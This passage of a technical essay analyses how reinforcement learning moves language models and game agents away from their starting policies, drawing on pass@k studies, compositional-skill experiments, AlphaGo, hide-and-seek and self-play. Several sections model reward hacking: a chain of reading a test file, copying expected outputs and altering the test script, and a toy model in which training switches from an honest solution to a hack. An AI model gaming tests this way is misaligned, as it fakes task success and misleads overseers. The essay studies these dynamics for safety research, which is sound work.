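- Each choice has its own logit, whereas a language model's choices share weights. Sharing could speed up the later stages or interfere with them.
- The learning rate of 0.01 applies to logits and is not comparable to an optimizer's learning rate.
- There is no KL penalty.
- The policy keeps enough variety to try the next behaviour 1% of the time. If training made outputs more uniform and reduced this to 0.1%, each stage would take 50,000 updates.

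The chain also depends heavily on the rewards along the way.

| What earns reward | Updates needed, approximately |
|---|---|
| Each of the three behaviours adds 1 | 15,000 |
| Opening the file adds nothing; the other two add 1 each | 255,000 |
| Only altering the script earns anything | 17 million |

When opening the file earns no reward itself, its only advantage comes from the 1% of cases in which copying follows. Opening and copying then have to become more likely together, starting from a joint probability of one in ten thousand, which takes about 250,000 updates. When only the last behaviour earns reward, the intermediate steps therefore offer little advantage over reaching that behaviour directly.

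If opening the file reduces reward by 0.1, and copying adds only about 0.01 on average, the net advantage of opening it is −0.09, and opening the file becomes half as common over about 56,000 updates. The policy will learn an intermediate behaviour that lowers reward only if the next behaviour follows often enough to make up for the loss, which here means a loss below about 0.01. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) proves something similar for a specially constructed sequence of decisions. At early points in that sequence, the best action's logit keeps falling until the policy has learned what to do at later ones.

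The chain can also stop because an early behaviour already earns full reward. For example, if copying the expected outputs passes every test, altering the script would earn no more reward.

### Early leads and late hacks

In 2026, Geodesic, an AI safety research group, published toy models of how a policy's starting probabilities affect what it learns. The models use a softmax policy with three actions and an update equivalent to GRPO with one update per batch and no division by the standard deviation.

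In one model with three actions, two earn the same high reward and the third earns less. The two good actions always have equal advantages, but the likelier one gets larger updates because the policy takes it more often. Geodesic proves that, with exact gradients, the ratio between their probabilities never stops growing. For example, if they start at 2% and 1%, solving the equations shows that the ratio reaches 16 to 1 by the time the third action's probability has fallen to about 10%, and 51 to 1 when it is near 1%. If the two good actions start out equally likely, chance determines which one takes over, and small batches with a high learning rate make the outcome more variable.

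This matters when two behaviours can earn the same reward in training. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*, a forum essay, gives the example of clean code and brittle code that merely passes the tests. Geodesic extends the model to two motives that produce the same actions in training but different actions elsewhere. Runs that begin with different mixes of the two motives look identical throughout training but behave differently in new situations.

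Geodesic's other main example has an honest solution and a reward hack, a way to collect reward without doing the task. The honest solution works on 80% of tasks and earns 0.8 on average, while the hack always works. If the two start out equally likely, the policy learns the hack. If the hack starts out much rarer, the policy learns the honest solution first, then switches to the hack if training continues long enough. With exact gradients, this model always ends at the highest reward. With sampled rollouts, a run can also sample the hack early and learn it directly, even from a starting point that looked safe over the same number of updates.

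With the reward gap of 0.2, the escape-time formula gives a delay of about 25,000 updates if the hack has a probability of 1% once the honest solution dominates. A run that stopped after 5,000 updates would look like a success. The policy learns the honest solution first only because it samples it more often. Learning it does not make the hack more likely, so the honest solution is not a stepping stone here.

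Geodesic presents these models as aids to intuition, not as proof that language models behave the same way. Each model has a single task, three options and no shared weights.

### Does stepwise training rule out startling strategies?

A more optimistic argument appears in online discussions of AI safety. Game-playing systems of the 2010s, such as OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents, often found startling ways to score well, while language models seem to do so less often. Part of the reason, on this argument, is that training methods increasingly limit how much one update can change the distribution over actions. If training rewards carrying someone out of a burning building through the front door, the policy will do that more often. It will not start blowing up the building to get the person out faster unless similar strategies have already succeeded.

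A chain of intermediate behaviours meets the argument's condition that "similar strategies have already succeeded". Copying expected outputs is similar to reading the test file, and altering the test script is similar to copying. By the time the policy alters the script, a similar strategy has succeeded thousands of times. Because each step only has to resemble the one before it, the policy can end up doing something very different from what the base model usually does. The argument still holds for direct leaps to a rare strategy and for paths where an intermediate step earns less reward.

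Limits on token probabilities also only weakly restrain plans, because a plan to alter a test script can consist of ordinary sentences and commands, each quite likely given what comes before. The argument is therefore a better guide to how a startling strategy will arrive than to whether one will. If one does, it should arrive gradually, with visible precursors that someone monitoring the run would have a chance to notice.

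### The dispute over pass@k

The best-known evidence suggests that such chains are uncommon in language models trained with standard RLVR. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models caught up and then overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

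In a separate run that the researchers trained themselves, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. Rich-get-richer dynamics would produce this pattern, since reinforcing the most common successful approach crowds out rarer ones. Some of the lost approaches might have led to the next intermediate behaviour in the chain.

A model that attempts a mathematics problem many times can reach the correct answer by luck. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the successful answers to problems that the models rarely solved, and found that lucky guesses did not explain their main result. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the base model had at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for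 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had one for five of six problems, leaving out an ambiguous case, and the trained model for four of six.

Yue and colleagues also measured how predictable the trained model's answers were to the base model, using perplexity, the exponential of the average surprise per token. These answers were about as predictable as the base model's own more typical ones. The researchers infer that the reasoning was already in the base model's distribution. However, the test used only two problems, and averaging over tokens can hide a rare strategy. Three one-in-a-hundred choices would make an answer a million times less likely, but would raise the perplexity of a thousand-token answer by only about 1.4%.

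The pass@k results show that these runs mostly made existing solutions more reliable, but they do not rule out that reinforcement learning can do more. The base models could already solve many of the problems, so a run could earn more reward without finding a new method. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much larger runs would change the result, and NVIDIA reports that its prolonged training runs produced gains on some puzzles that the base model could not solve even with many attempts.

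Pass@k also has limits as evidence for either side of the dispute, because it counts correct answers without measuring how the model found them. A model could adopt a new strategy on problems it could already solve, and pass@k would not change. It could also go from almost no successes to many without any new strategy. If a problem needs 100 correct steps and each succeeds 90% of the time, the model solves it about once in 38,000 attempts. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the model solves it in 37% of attempts with the same method.

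A score of zero also doesn't prove that the true success rate is zero. If all 128 attempts fail, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Showing that a strategy is rarer than one in a million, at the same confidence level, would take about three million attempts without a success.

### Tasks that the base model fails at every attempt

Controlled tasks make it easier to see where a new ability came from. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) built programming problems from Manufactoria, a puzzle game in which players design machines that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a new text syntax for the machines, so no model could have seen solutions in pretraining. In one family of problems, the machine has to accept tapes that contain a certain colour pattern. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, solved none of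 the 100 test problems in 128 attempts at each.

Plain GRPO made no progress when only programs that passed every test earned reward. Sun and colleagues then gave partial reward for the share of tests passed. The programs' improvement levelled off after about 100 updates, with almost none of them fully correct. They started a second run from this model with the original all-or-nothing reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 updates, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

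The long plateau and sudden rise resemble the escape-time curve, in which a rare behaviour stays at low probability for most of the wait. A sudden rise in success could therefore come from steady reinforcement of something the policy had been doing occasionally for hundreds of updates, without a sudden discovery.

The failure of plain GRPO is stronger evidence than the zero at pass@128. Zero successes in 12,800 attempts is still consistent with an average success rate of about one in 4,300, and at 768 rollouts per update, the model could then have produced a correct program about every six updates. Since plain training failed but training after the warm-up succeeded, partial success seems to have served as an intermediate step towards correct programs, though the researchers introduced that step by changing the reward.

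Sun and colleagues also tested whether easier problems could have the same effect. After training the model on basic puzzles, they trained one version to match patterns in the tape and another to treat the tape as a number and compare it with a threshold. Although the two practice sets were about equally difficult, pattern matching led to near-complete mastery of the target problems, while number comparison left the model at a low success rate. An intermediate task has to make the target behaviour more likely, and earning reward on a task of similar difficulty is not enough. On a harder family of puzzles, even the partial-reward method failed. The share of tests passed rose a little, but the model never produced a fully correct program.

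Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, came closer to observing a chain directly. They trained a small model from scratch on a made-up grammar in which a symbol can expand into a string, such as *b* into *dff*. During reinforcement learning, the model had to contract a long string back to one target symbol within 256 tokens. At difficulty 1, the ordinary step-by-step solution fits within that limit. Each further level needs one more step, so the model must find shortcuts to stay within it. The model was rewarded only for reaching the right symbol in the right format.

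With 1,024 attempts at each problem, the base model solved 62.5% of problems at difficulty 1, 18.75% at difficulty 2, 6.25% at difficulty 3 and none at difficulties 4 and 5. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems at difficulties 4 and 5 within 16 attempts, although its training had included nothing above difficulty 3.

Because the grammar is known, Abdulsalam and colleagues could classify every step the model wrote. At first, training mainly strengthened ordinary contractions. From about update 5,000, the model increasingly used valid shortcuts that combined several contractions in sequence, and by about update 12,500 these shortcuts outnumbered ordinary contractions. Shortcuts that combined independent contractions appeared even later. The model also reused shortcuts it had found earlier, building up a repertoire.

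No one rewarded these shortcuts directly, but the mix of problems made them useful in stages. At difficulty 2, the model needs to save only one step, so a single shortcut can be enough to solve the problem. Models that learn several shortcuts this way can then combine them on harder problems. Pretraining had taught every component of the shortcuts, so the new procedures were combinations of familiar parts.

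The reward did not check whether the intermediate steps were valid, so the model could earn it with invalid ones. A comparison method that fine-tuned the model on its own successful answers produced many invalid shortcuts, while GRPO produced fewer. Abdulsalam and colleagues explain that fine-tuning copies everything in a successful answer, including its mistakes, while GRPO also lowers the probability of steps that are common in failures. GRPO would not discourage an invalid step that reliably earns reward.

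The central test was repeated with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits. Within 16 attempts, the trained model found valid compressed solutions that its starting version rarely produced in 1,024. The result therefore depends less on a toy model, but training may still have amplified solutions that the starting version could already produce.

### Combining skills one level at a time

Another group of experiments tests whether models can learn to combine skills they already have. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model a set of invented string functions with uninformative names, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. When this training used only single functions, the model got better at those but did not learn to combine them. When it included problems that nest one function inside another, the model also improved on deeper combinations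 it had never seen in training. Fine-tuning on successful answers did not have this effect.

These results may also explain the pass@k dispute. Extra attempts closed the gap between the base and trained models on single functions and, to a lesser extent, on pairs, as Yue and colleagues would predict. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* reports that the gap persisted on combinations of three or more, even with many attempts. A benchmark of mostly problems within the base model's reach would not show this difference.

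Other work agrees that practising skills separately is usually not enough for a model to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often exceeded 69% on individual mathematics skills after reinforcement learning but mostly failed on problems that required two of them together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks improves the component skills, but training on the components helps much less with the combined tasks. Sun and colleagues found an exception in code that simulates bouncing balls. After training on separate features, such as moving containers and gravity, their model solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined features, compared with almost none before. They suggest that merging two pieces of a program is easier than inventing a new line of reasoning. The model still solved almost none of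 the problems that needed a qualitatively different solution.

Training on combined problems helps models solve problems with one more level of combination. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of existing problems so that the answer to one became an input to the other, then tested models on chains of three.

| Model size | Accuracy on chains of three, ordinary training | With training on pairs |
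|---|---|---|
| 4B | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8B | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14B | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30B | 58.5% | 78.4% |

These gains are large, but the models could already solve many chains of three, so the gains are not evidence that training produced a strategy that was practically absent before.

Reinforcement learning can fail completely when it starts on tasks too far beyond what the model can already do. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) trained models on chains of four string functions. Without a warm-up, reinforcement learning stayed below 3% accuracy even with 80 million tokens of training. A supervised warm-up on composed examples reached about 40% on one version of the task and 48% on another, and reinforcement learning then raised these to about 50% and 61% with half the token budget.

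*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a similar failure and presents it as conflicting with Yuan and colleagues' results. Its models knew the individual skills, but reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts achieved nothing unless earlier fine-tuning had included two-part examples. The conflict may be smaller than it appears, because Yuan and colleagues trained on two-function problems, the nearest step up from single skills, while *Select and Improve* began reinforcement learning at three parts. If a model almost never solves a three-part problem, there are almost no successes to reinforce. Neither experiment shows whether the missing two-part step or some other difference in the models explains the results.

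*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) states a condition that fits most of these findings. In its controlled experiments, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 above the base model only when pretraining had covered the task lightly and the training problems were at the limit of what the model could do. The model gained no new ability from easier problems and got no usable signal from harder ones. That limit moves as the model improves, so a long run needs progressively harder problems.

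Researchers arranged that supply deliberately in most of these experiments. A large mixture of training tasks could provide it by accident, including for behaviours no one intended to teach. But Sun and colleagues point out that in a large mixture the model trains on any one hard problem less often, which makes rare successes on it even harder to reinforce.

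## What game-playing systems trained from scratch show

In a competitive game, self-play automatically gives a policy stronger opponents as it improves, because it trains against copies of itself. Between 2016 and 2022, researchers used self-play to build systems for Go, chess, StarCraft II and Diplomacy. Some started from human games and others from random play, so comparing them can show how much the starting policy mattered.

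### Go from a human start

In *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) described AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind that plays the board game Go. They first trained a policy network on 30 million positions from an online Go server, until it predicted the expert player's move 57% of the time. They then copied its weights into a second network and trained that by reinforcement learning, playing it against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. This stage used 10,000 batches of 128 games, or 1.28 million games in total.

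The training of AlphaGo's policy network is the method in this history most like reinforcement learning on a language model. The network started from human data, then learned by plain policy gradient from its own games, without a stronger player to imitate. The trained network beat its starting version in more than 80% of games, which is roughly the gap between neighbouring amateur ranks. Its choice of moves also became narrower. When AlphaGo used a policy network to suggest moves for its search, the human-trained network worked better than the stronger one. Silver and colleagues presume that this is because humans consider a diverse set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. The pass@k results for language models follow a similar pattern, with better first attempts and less variety.

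In matches, AlphaGo chose its moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations from the current position. At each point, a simulation takes the move with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a)+u(s,a),\qquad u(s,a)\propto\frac{P(s,a)}{1+N(s,a)}$$

where Q is the average evaluation of the positions that the move has led to, P is the policy network's probability for the move, and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. A low P makes the search slow to try a move, but a high enough Q can outweigh it.

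AlphaGo's most famous move was the 37th of its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. According to a Go player quoted by Google Arts & Culture, AlphaGo calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a human would choose it. The essay *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* argues that the search must have assigned the move a very high value to overcome such a low probability. With 36 stones already played, a player choosing at random among the roughly 325 empty points would have picked the move about 30 times as often, so training on human data had made it much less likely than it would be under an untrained policy.

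Move 37, which is sometimes taken as proof that reinforcement learning escapes human habits, came from a search AlphaGo ran during the match, not from a policy that had drifted towards the move over many updates. However, the search used a value network that had learned from self-play.

### Go, chess and shogi from random play

In 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, dropped the human games altogether. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, began with random weights and knew only the rules. It used search during training as well as in matches:

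1. In each position, a search of 1,600 simulations, guided by the current network, produces a probability π for each move.
2. The program plays a move drawn from those probabilities and continues until the game ends.
3. The optimizer adjusts the network so that its move probabilities match π and its evaluation of each position matches the game's result.
4. If the new network wins more than 55% of 400 games against the best network so far, it takes over the job of generating games.

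The 55% test guards against a bad update, but it compares the new network only with the current best one, and no other step in the procedure measures how far the network has moved from its starting point.

Later that year, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) applied a simpler version, AlphaZero, to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. AlphaZero dropped the 55% test and updated a single network continually.

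| Training run | Start | Self-play games | Updates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo's policy network | Human games | 1.28 million | 10,000 | Won over 80% of games against its starting version |
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | Random | 4.9 million | 700,000 | 100–0 against the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | Random | 29 million | 3.1 million | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |
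| AlphaZero, chess | Random | 44 million | 700,000 | 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses against Stockfish |
| AlphaZero, shogi | Random | 24 million | 700,000 | 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses against Elmo |
| AlphaZero, Go | Random | 21 million | 700,000 | 60–40 against the 3-day AlphaGo Zero |

AlphaGo Master comes closest to a controlled test of the starting point. It used the same learning algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games, and it beat top professionals 60–0 online. It lost 89–11 to AlphaGo Zero, but the match can't show whether the human start held it back, because Master also used handcrafted input features and an older way of evaluating positions.

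The corner sequences AlphaGo Zero played, called joseki, are more informative about the path of training. It discovered several that human professionals use, played them often for a time, and then moved on to others. It most often played a weak corner move after 10 hours, a sequence common in professional play after 47 hours, and later a new variation of that sequence. This is the pattern we would expect if the professional sequence were a stepping stone to the variation, although Silver and colleagues did not test whether the variation depended on it. The language-model runs, whose paths were nearly straight, have not shown this kind of turn.

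AlphaZero learned chess without human games, yet it discovered all 12 of the most common human openings and played each of them frequently during training. The similarity must therefore come from the game itself. By the same reasoning, if a language model still resembles its base model after a long run, its starting weights are not necessarily the cause. Human-like reasoning may be a good way to solve the problems.

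### Hide-and-seek: a chain of strategies

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) produced the clearest observed chain of stepping stones in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*. They trained teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated physical world with walls, movable boxes and ramps. At each time step, the hiders got +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers got the opposite. For the first 40% of each episode, the seekers could not move and neither team received a reward. The only other training signal was a penalty for leaving the play area, so neither team was directly rewarded for using boxes or ramps.

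| Strategy | Team | Episodes before it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Both | Early in training |
| Building a fort from boxes | Hiders | About 25 million |
| Using a ramp to climb into the fort | Seekers | About 100 million |
| Locking the ramps far away | Hiders | About 110 million |
| Riding on top of a box to the fort ("box surfing") | Seekers | About 380 million |
| Locking all the boxes first | Hiders | Later; no count given |

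Box surfing depended on an oversight in the simulation that let agents push themselves along without touching the ground. A seeker standing on a box could therefore hold on to it and move it across the floor. To get onto the box, the seeker had to climb a ramp that the hiders had locked in place. A random policy would practically never complete this sequence, and at the start of training it would have gained little from it because there were no forts to enter.

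The chain had two causes. The seekers had already learned to climb ramps, which made their next skill more likely. The hiders responded by locking the ramps away, which removed the easier way in and changed which behaviours earned reward. In a training run with a fixed task and no opponent, only the effect of earlier skills would remain.

These results also weaken the optimistic argument that limiting each update rules out surprising strategies. Baker and colleagues trained the agents with PPO, which clips probability ratios, and the agents still learned box surfing. The limit on each update may have delayed this strategy, which emerged 270 million episodes after the hiders had learned to lock the ramps. During that interval, the researchers believed that the agents had already reached the last stage.

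Reward was a poor guide to the agents' behaviour. In a competitive game, each side's reward depends on the other side's progress, and the hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learned to defend against surfing. Baker and colleagues tracked the stages by measuring how far boxes and ramps moved and how many the agents locked, but surfing only slightly increased box movement. Precursors can give warning only if someone is measuring the right behaviour.

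The chain of stages was also sensitive to the training setup. With batches of 64,000 short segments of play, the default model reached ramp defence after 132 million episodes and 34 hours, but training with batches of 16,000 or fewer never converged. Removing the walls cut the number of stages from six to four, and to two when each team had only one agent. When the training algorithm's value estimates could use only what an agent could see, the agents never got past ramp use with the same amount of compute.

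A variant with food shows that an easier solution can keep agents from progressing to a better one. Hiders earned extra reward for eating food that reappeared at random places within a central square, so the best strategy was to build a fort around the whole square. The hiders learned this after about 15 billion samples when the square's sides were one-sixth the length of the play area's, and after 45 billion when they were one-fifth. At one-quarter, the hiders ignored the food and settled on building a small fort that protected only themselves.

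Even the successful chain ended. Baker and colleagues expected no further strategies in the original environment, because its range of possible strategies was limited.

### Systems kept close to human play

StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game, has so many possible actions at each moment that random play rarely leads to anything useful. In *Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) therefore trained their system, AlphaStar, on human replays first, and kept a KL penalty towards the human-trained policy throughout reinforcement learning. The human-trained policy ranked above 84% of human players, and the final system ranked above 99.8%. A policy can thus become much stronger while a penalty keeps it near human play, although the result does not show what AlphaStar would have learned without the penalty. Agents trained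 with no human data did far worse, so in this game starting from human play seems to have helped the system find more strategies than it ruled out.

Diplomacy, a seven-player board game, gives a different reason to stay near human play. Players write their orders in secret and often need support from other players' armies, so success depends on anticipating what the others will do. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin and colleagues trained an agent without human data on a version of the game that allows no communication. The agent became superhuman in a two-player variant, but in the full seven-player game it learned a style of play incompatible with that of agents trained on human games.

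The difference comes from the structure of the games. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy does at least as well as expected against any opponent. With seven players, there can be many equilibria, each with its own conventions about whom to support and when. Self-play can settle on any of them, and an agent that plays optimally among copies of itself may do badly among people.

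*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin and colleagues, 2022) addressed this by penalizing its agent, Diplodocus, for diverging from a policy that imitates humans. In a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, two versions of Diplodocus scored higher on average than everyone else who played more than two games. They ranked first and third by Elo, a rating scale based on game results.

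Diplomacy therefore shows that a policy can drift far without gaining any real ability if several different conventions earn the same reward. A language model rewarded only for working with copies of itself could drift in the same way, but a mathematics checker does not reward a convention just because other agents share it.

### How far the analogy with language models holds

**Pretraining can both help and hinder later reinforcement learning.** A new Go network spreads its probability over a few hundred legal moves, so no single move is very rare, and every finished game has a winner to learn from. A language model with random weights and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would produce random tokens, and would write a particular ten-token answer once in 10⁵⁰ attempts on average, so reinforcement learning would have no successes to reinforce. Pretraining supplies the first successes, which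 makes large shifts over a long run possible. But it also makes some behaviours much rarer than chance, as training on human games did for move 37.

**Search gives the policy stronger moves to learn from than its own**, which is probably the most important difference. In a tournament with five seconds per move, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. A 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games, and a 2,130-point lead corresponds to odds of about 200,000 to 1. Training used a shorter search, about 0.4 seconds per move, but Silver and colleagues report that it also usually picked much stronger moves than the network alone.

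A search target also removes the long wait that rare behaviours face under policy gradients. The network minimizes the cross-entropy between its probabilities *p* and the search's probabilities π, and the gradient for a move's logit is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta(a)}\Big(-\sum_b \pi(b)\ln p(b)\Big)=p(a)-\pi(a)$$

The update towards the move the search prefers does not shrink when the network rarely picks that move. Suppose there are two moves, and the network gives the better one a probability of one in a million while the search gives it 90%. With a learning rate of 0.01, the network's probability for that move reaches 50% after about 830 updates, compared with about 50 million under the plain policy gradient. The search must find the move first. Standard RLVR has no comparable teacher, so it should drift towards rare strategies much more slowly.

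**AlphaGo Zero also forced itself to explore.** At the start of each search, it replaced a quarter of the network's probabilities with random noise:

$$P(s,a)=0.75\,p_a+0.25\,\eta_a$$

The noise is drawn so that most of it falls on a few moves. With 326 legal moves, a given move receives more than a tenth of the noise in about one search in 140. It starts that search with a probability of at least 2.5%, even if the network gives it only 0.01%. The search can try the move dozens of times and reject it if it is bad. Language-model training usually relies on ordinary sampling instead. An odd move in Go still leaves a legal position, but replacing a quarter of the probability at each token with noise would make most of a language model's answers unreadable.

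**The rules of a game give exact rewards with little computation.** AlphaZero's chess run scored 44 million games in nine hours, and the rules always determined the winner correctly. In language-model training, checks on mathematics answers and code come closest to this, but rollouts are much longer and the checks can have gaps. These differences limit how far language-model runs can go for a given budget, but they don't keep the models near intended behaviour. The hide-and-seek agents found their most surprising strategy through a flaw in the simulation.

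**Update counts are hard to compare between AlphaGo Zero and language-model runs.** AlphaGo Zero made 700,000 updates, several hundred times as many as the language-model runs that researchers have tested for straight paths. But it generated games in rounds of 25,000, so its 4.9 million games amount to about 196 rounds, and each update drew on the latest 500,000 games, or 20 rounds. A strictly on-policy language-model run generates a new round of rollouts for every update, so it has more rounds of data than AlphaGo Zero after only 200 updates.

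AlphaGo Zero is therefore weak evidence that many small on-policy steps add up. It better supports the claim that a few hundred rounds of learning from a stronger teacher can make a random policy better than all human players. The hide-and-seek experiment fits the stepping-stone argument better, because its agents had no search and learned by PPO from recent play. However, their opponents kept creating new tasks for them, and most language-model runs have no similar source of new tasks.

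### Self-play for language models

Since 2025, several groups have tried to give language models this missing ingredient. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao and colleagues had one model write programming puzzles and solve them, while a program that runs code checked the answers. The model earned a reward of

$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \bar r=0 \text{ or } \bar r=1\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

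for proposing a puzzle, where $\bar r$ is its own average success rate at solving it. Puzzles that it always or never solved earned nothing, and the best ones were those it solved only occasionally. The target moves as the model improves, as the opponent does in Go.

Training without any human-written problems raised average scores on coding and mathematics benchmarks by 5.7 percentage points for a 3-billion-parameter model, 10.2 for a 7-billion one and 13.2 for a 14-billion one. The "zero" in the title refers only to the lack of human-written problems, since all three models had already been pretrained. The larger models gained more, which suggests that the method depends on what models learn in pretraining.

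*SPIRAL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter base model on Kuhn poker, a simplified competitive game with three cards. This improved the model's results by 8.6% on mathematics and 8.4% on general reasoning. Poker doesn't teach mathematics directly, so the gains probably came from making general habits more frequent, such as working through cases and calculating expected values. This transfer is useful, but it looks more like amplifying existing habits than discovering a new strategy.

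Self-play is harder to sustain when nothing outside the model checks the answers. *R-Zero* (Huang et al., 2025) trained one copy of a model to pose difficult mathematics questions and another to answer them, treating the majority vote of several attempts as the correct answer. A 4-billion-parameter model gained 6.5 points on mathematics benchmarks. But as the questions became harder, the share of majority answers that were correct fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds. In Go, the rules determine the winner, so the reward stays accurate as the players improve.

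Software offers a more reliable check. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) had a model insert bugs into real code repositories and then repair them, and used tests to check each repair. The model's score rose by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming issues, and by 7.8 on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Of these methods, this is the most like hide-and-seek, because the environment is rich, progress in either role makes the other harder, and the model could exploit a flaw in the tests just as the hide-and-seek agents exploited the flaw in the simulated physics.

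## What limits drift when nothing ties the model to its base

A run without a KL penalty can still end close to its base model. The policy may reach a good solution nearby, run out of prompts that still provide a training signal, or produce outputs too similar to uncover new behaviour. Each of these can slow or stop drift, but none does so reliably over a long run.

### A preference for the nearest solution

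In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues used four tasks to test the idea that on-policy training settles on the nearest of several good solutions. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model learned mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use in separate runs, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model learned to pick up a can. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning at the same accuracy on the new task. As the models improved on the new task, their performance on earlier tasks hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning. It fell most sharply in mathematics, where even small gains on the new task came with large losses on earlier ones.

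Reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning in two ways that might explain this. It trains on the model's own outputs, and it makes bad answers less likely as well as good ones more likely. On the chemistry task, a method that trained only on the model's own correct answers behaved like GRPO, while a method that used an outside model's wrong answers as negative examples behaved like supervised fine-tuning. Training on the model's own outputs therefore seems to matter more than using negative examples.

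In a small but stricter test, a network classified images of handwritten digits. Any digit with the same parity as the one shown counted as correct, so many output distributions were equally accurate. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which of these was closest to the starting network and generated labels from it. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. On-policy sampling seems to help because it leads to a nearby distribution, and a supervised method that reaches one can do just as well.

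In the same experiment, the size of the weight changes was a much weaker predictor of forgetting than KL divergence, with an R² of 0.34 to 0.58 compared with 0.96. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a looser link between KL divergence and forgetting. Across its models, methods and datasets, KL divergence had a correlation of 0.52 with lost performance, and a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting.

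Shenfeld and colleagues explain the preference by describing training with right-or-wrong rewards as two alternating projections:

$$q_t=\arg\min_{q\in P^*} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi_t),\qquad \pi_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_t\,\|\,\pi)$$

Here P* is the set of distributions that always succeed, and Π is the set of policies that the network can represent. The first projection keeps only the successful rollouts and rescales their probabilities. The second fits the policy to the result. Under suitable conditions, repeating the two projections leads to the always-successful policy with the smallest KL divergence from the base model. If the base model solves a problem by algebra 20% of the time, by trial and error 10% of the time and otherwise fails, that policy uses algebra two-thirds of the time and trial and error the other third.

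### How far away the nearest solution can be

The same reasoning gives the least drift that any improvement requires. Suppose that training raises the success rate on a prompt from *p* to *s*. The divergence from the base model splits into a part for the success rate and a part for changes within the successes and within the failures:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)= s\ln\frac{s}{p}+(1-s)\ln\frac{1-s}{1-p}+s\,D_{\text{succ}}+(1-s)\,D_{\text{fail}}$$

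The last two terms cannot be negative. They are zero when the successful answers keep their frequencies relative to one another and the failed answers do too, so the minimum total is the sum of the first two terms.

| Success rate in the base model | Least drift to reach 90% (nats) | The same change with the base model first (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.79 | 1.03 |
| 1% | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 12.1 | 2.3 |

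The right-hand column matters because Shenfeld and colleagues' law of forgetting uses the KL divergence with the base model first, while their theorem minimizes it with the trained policy first. With the base model first, learning a one-in-a-million behaviour gives almost the same value as learning a one-in-a-hundred behaviour, because the divergence is averaged over the base model's outputs. A low value on the measure that best predicts forgetting therefore does not rule out that the trained model has learned a strategy the base model would almost never have used.

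In the ideal case, the number of steps doesn't affect where training ends. A trainer could raise the success rate from 1% to 90% in one projection or in a thousand small ones, each aimed at a slightly higher rate. Both routes end at the same policy, 3.8 nats from the base model, because every projection preserves the relative frequencies among the successes and among the failures. The idealised update that took a strategy from one in a million to even odds works the same way, so its 6.2 nats of drift was the least possible for that increase.

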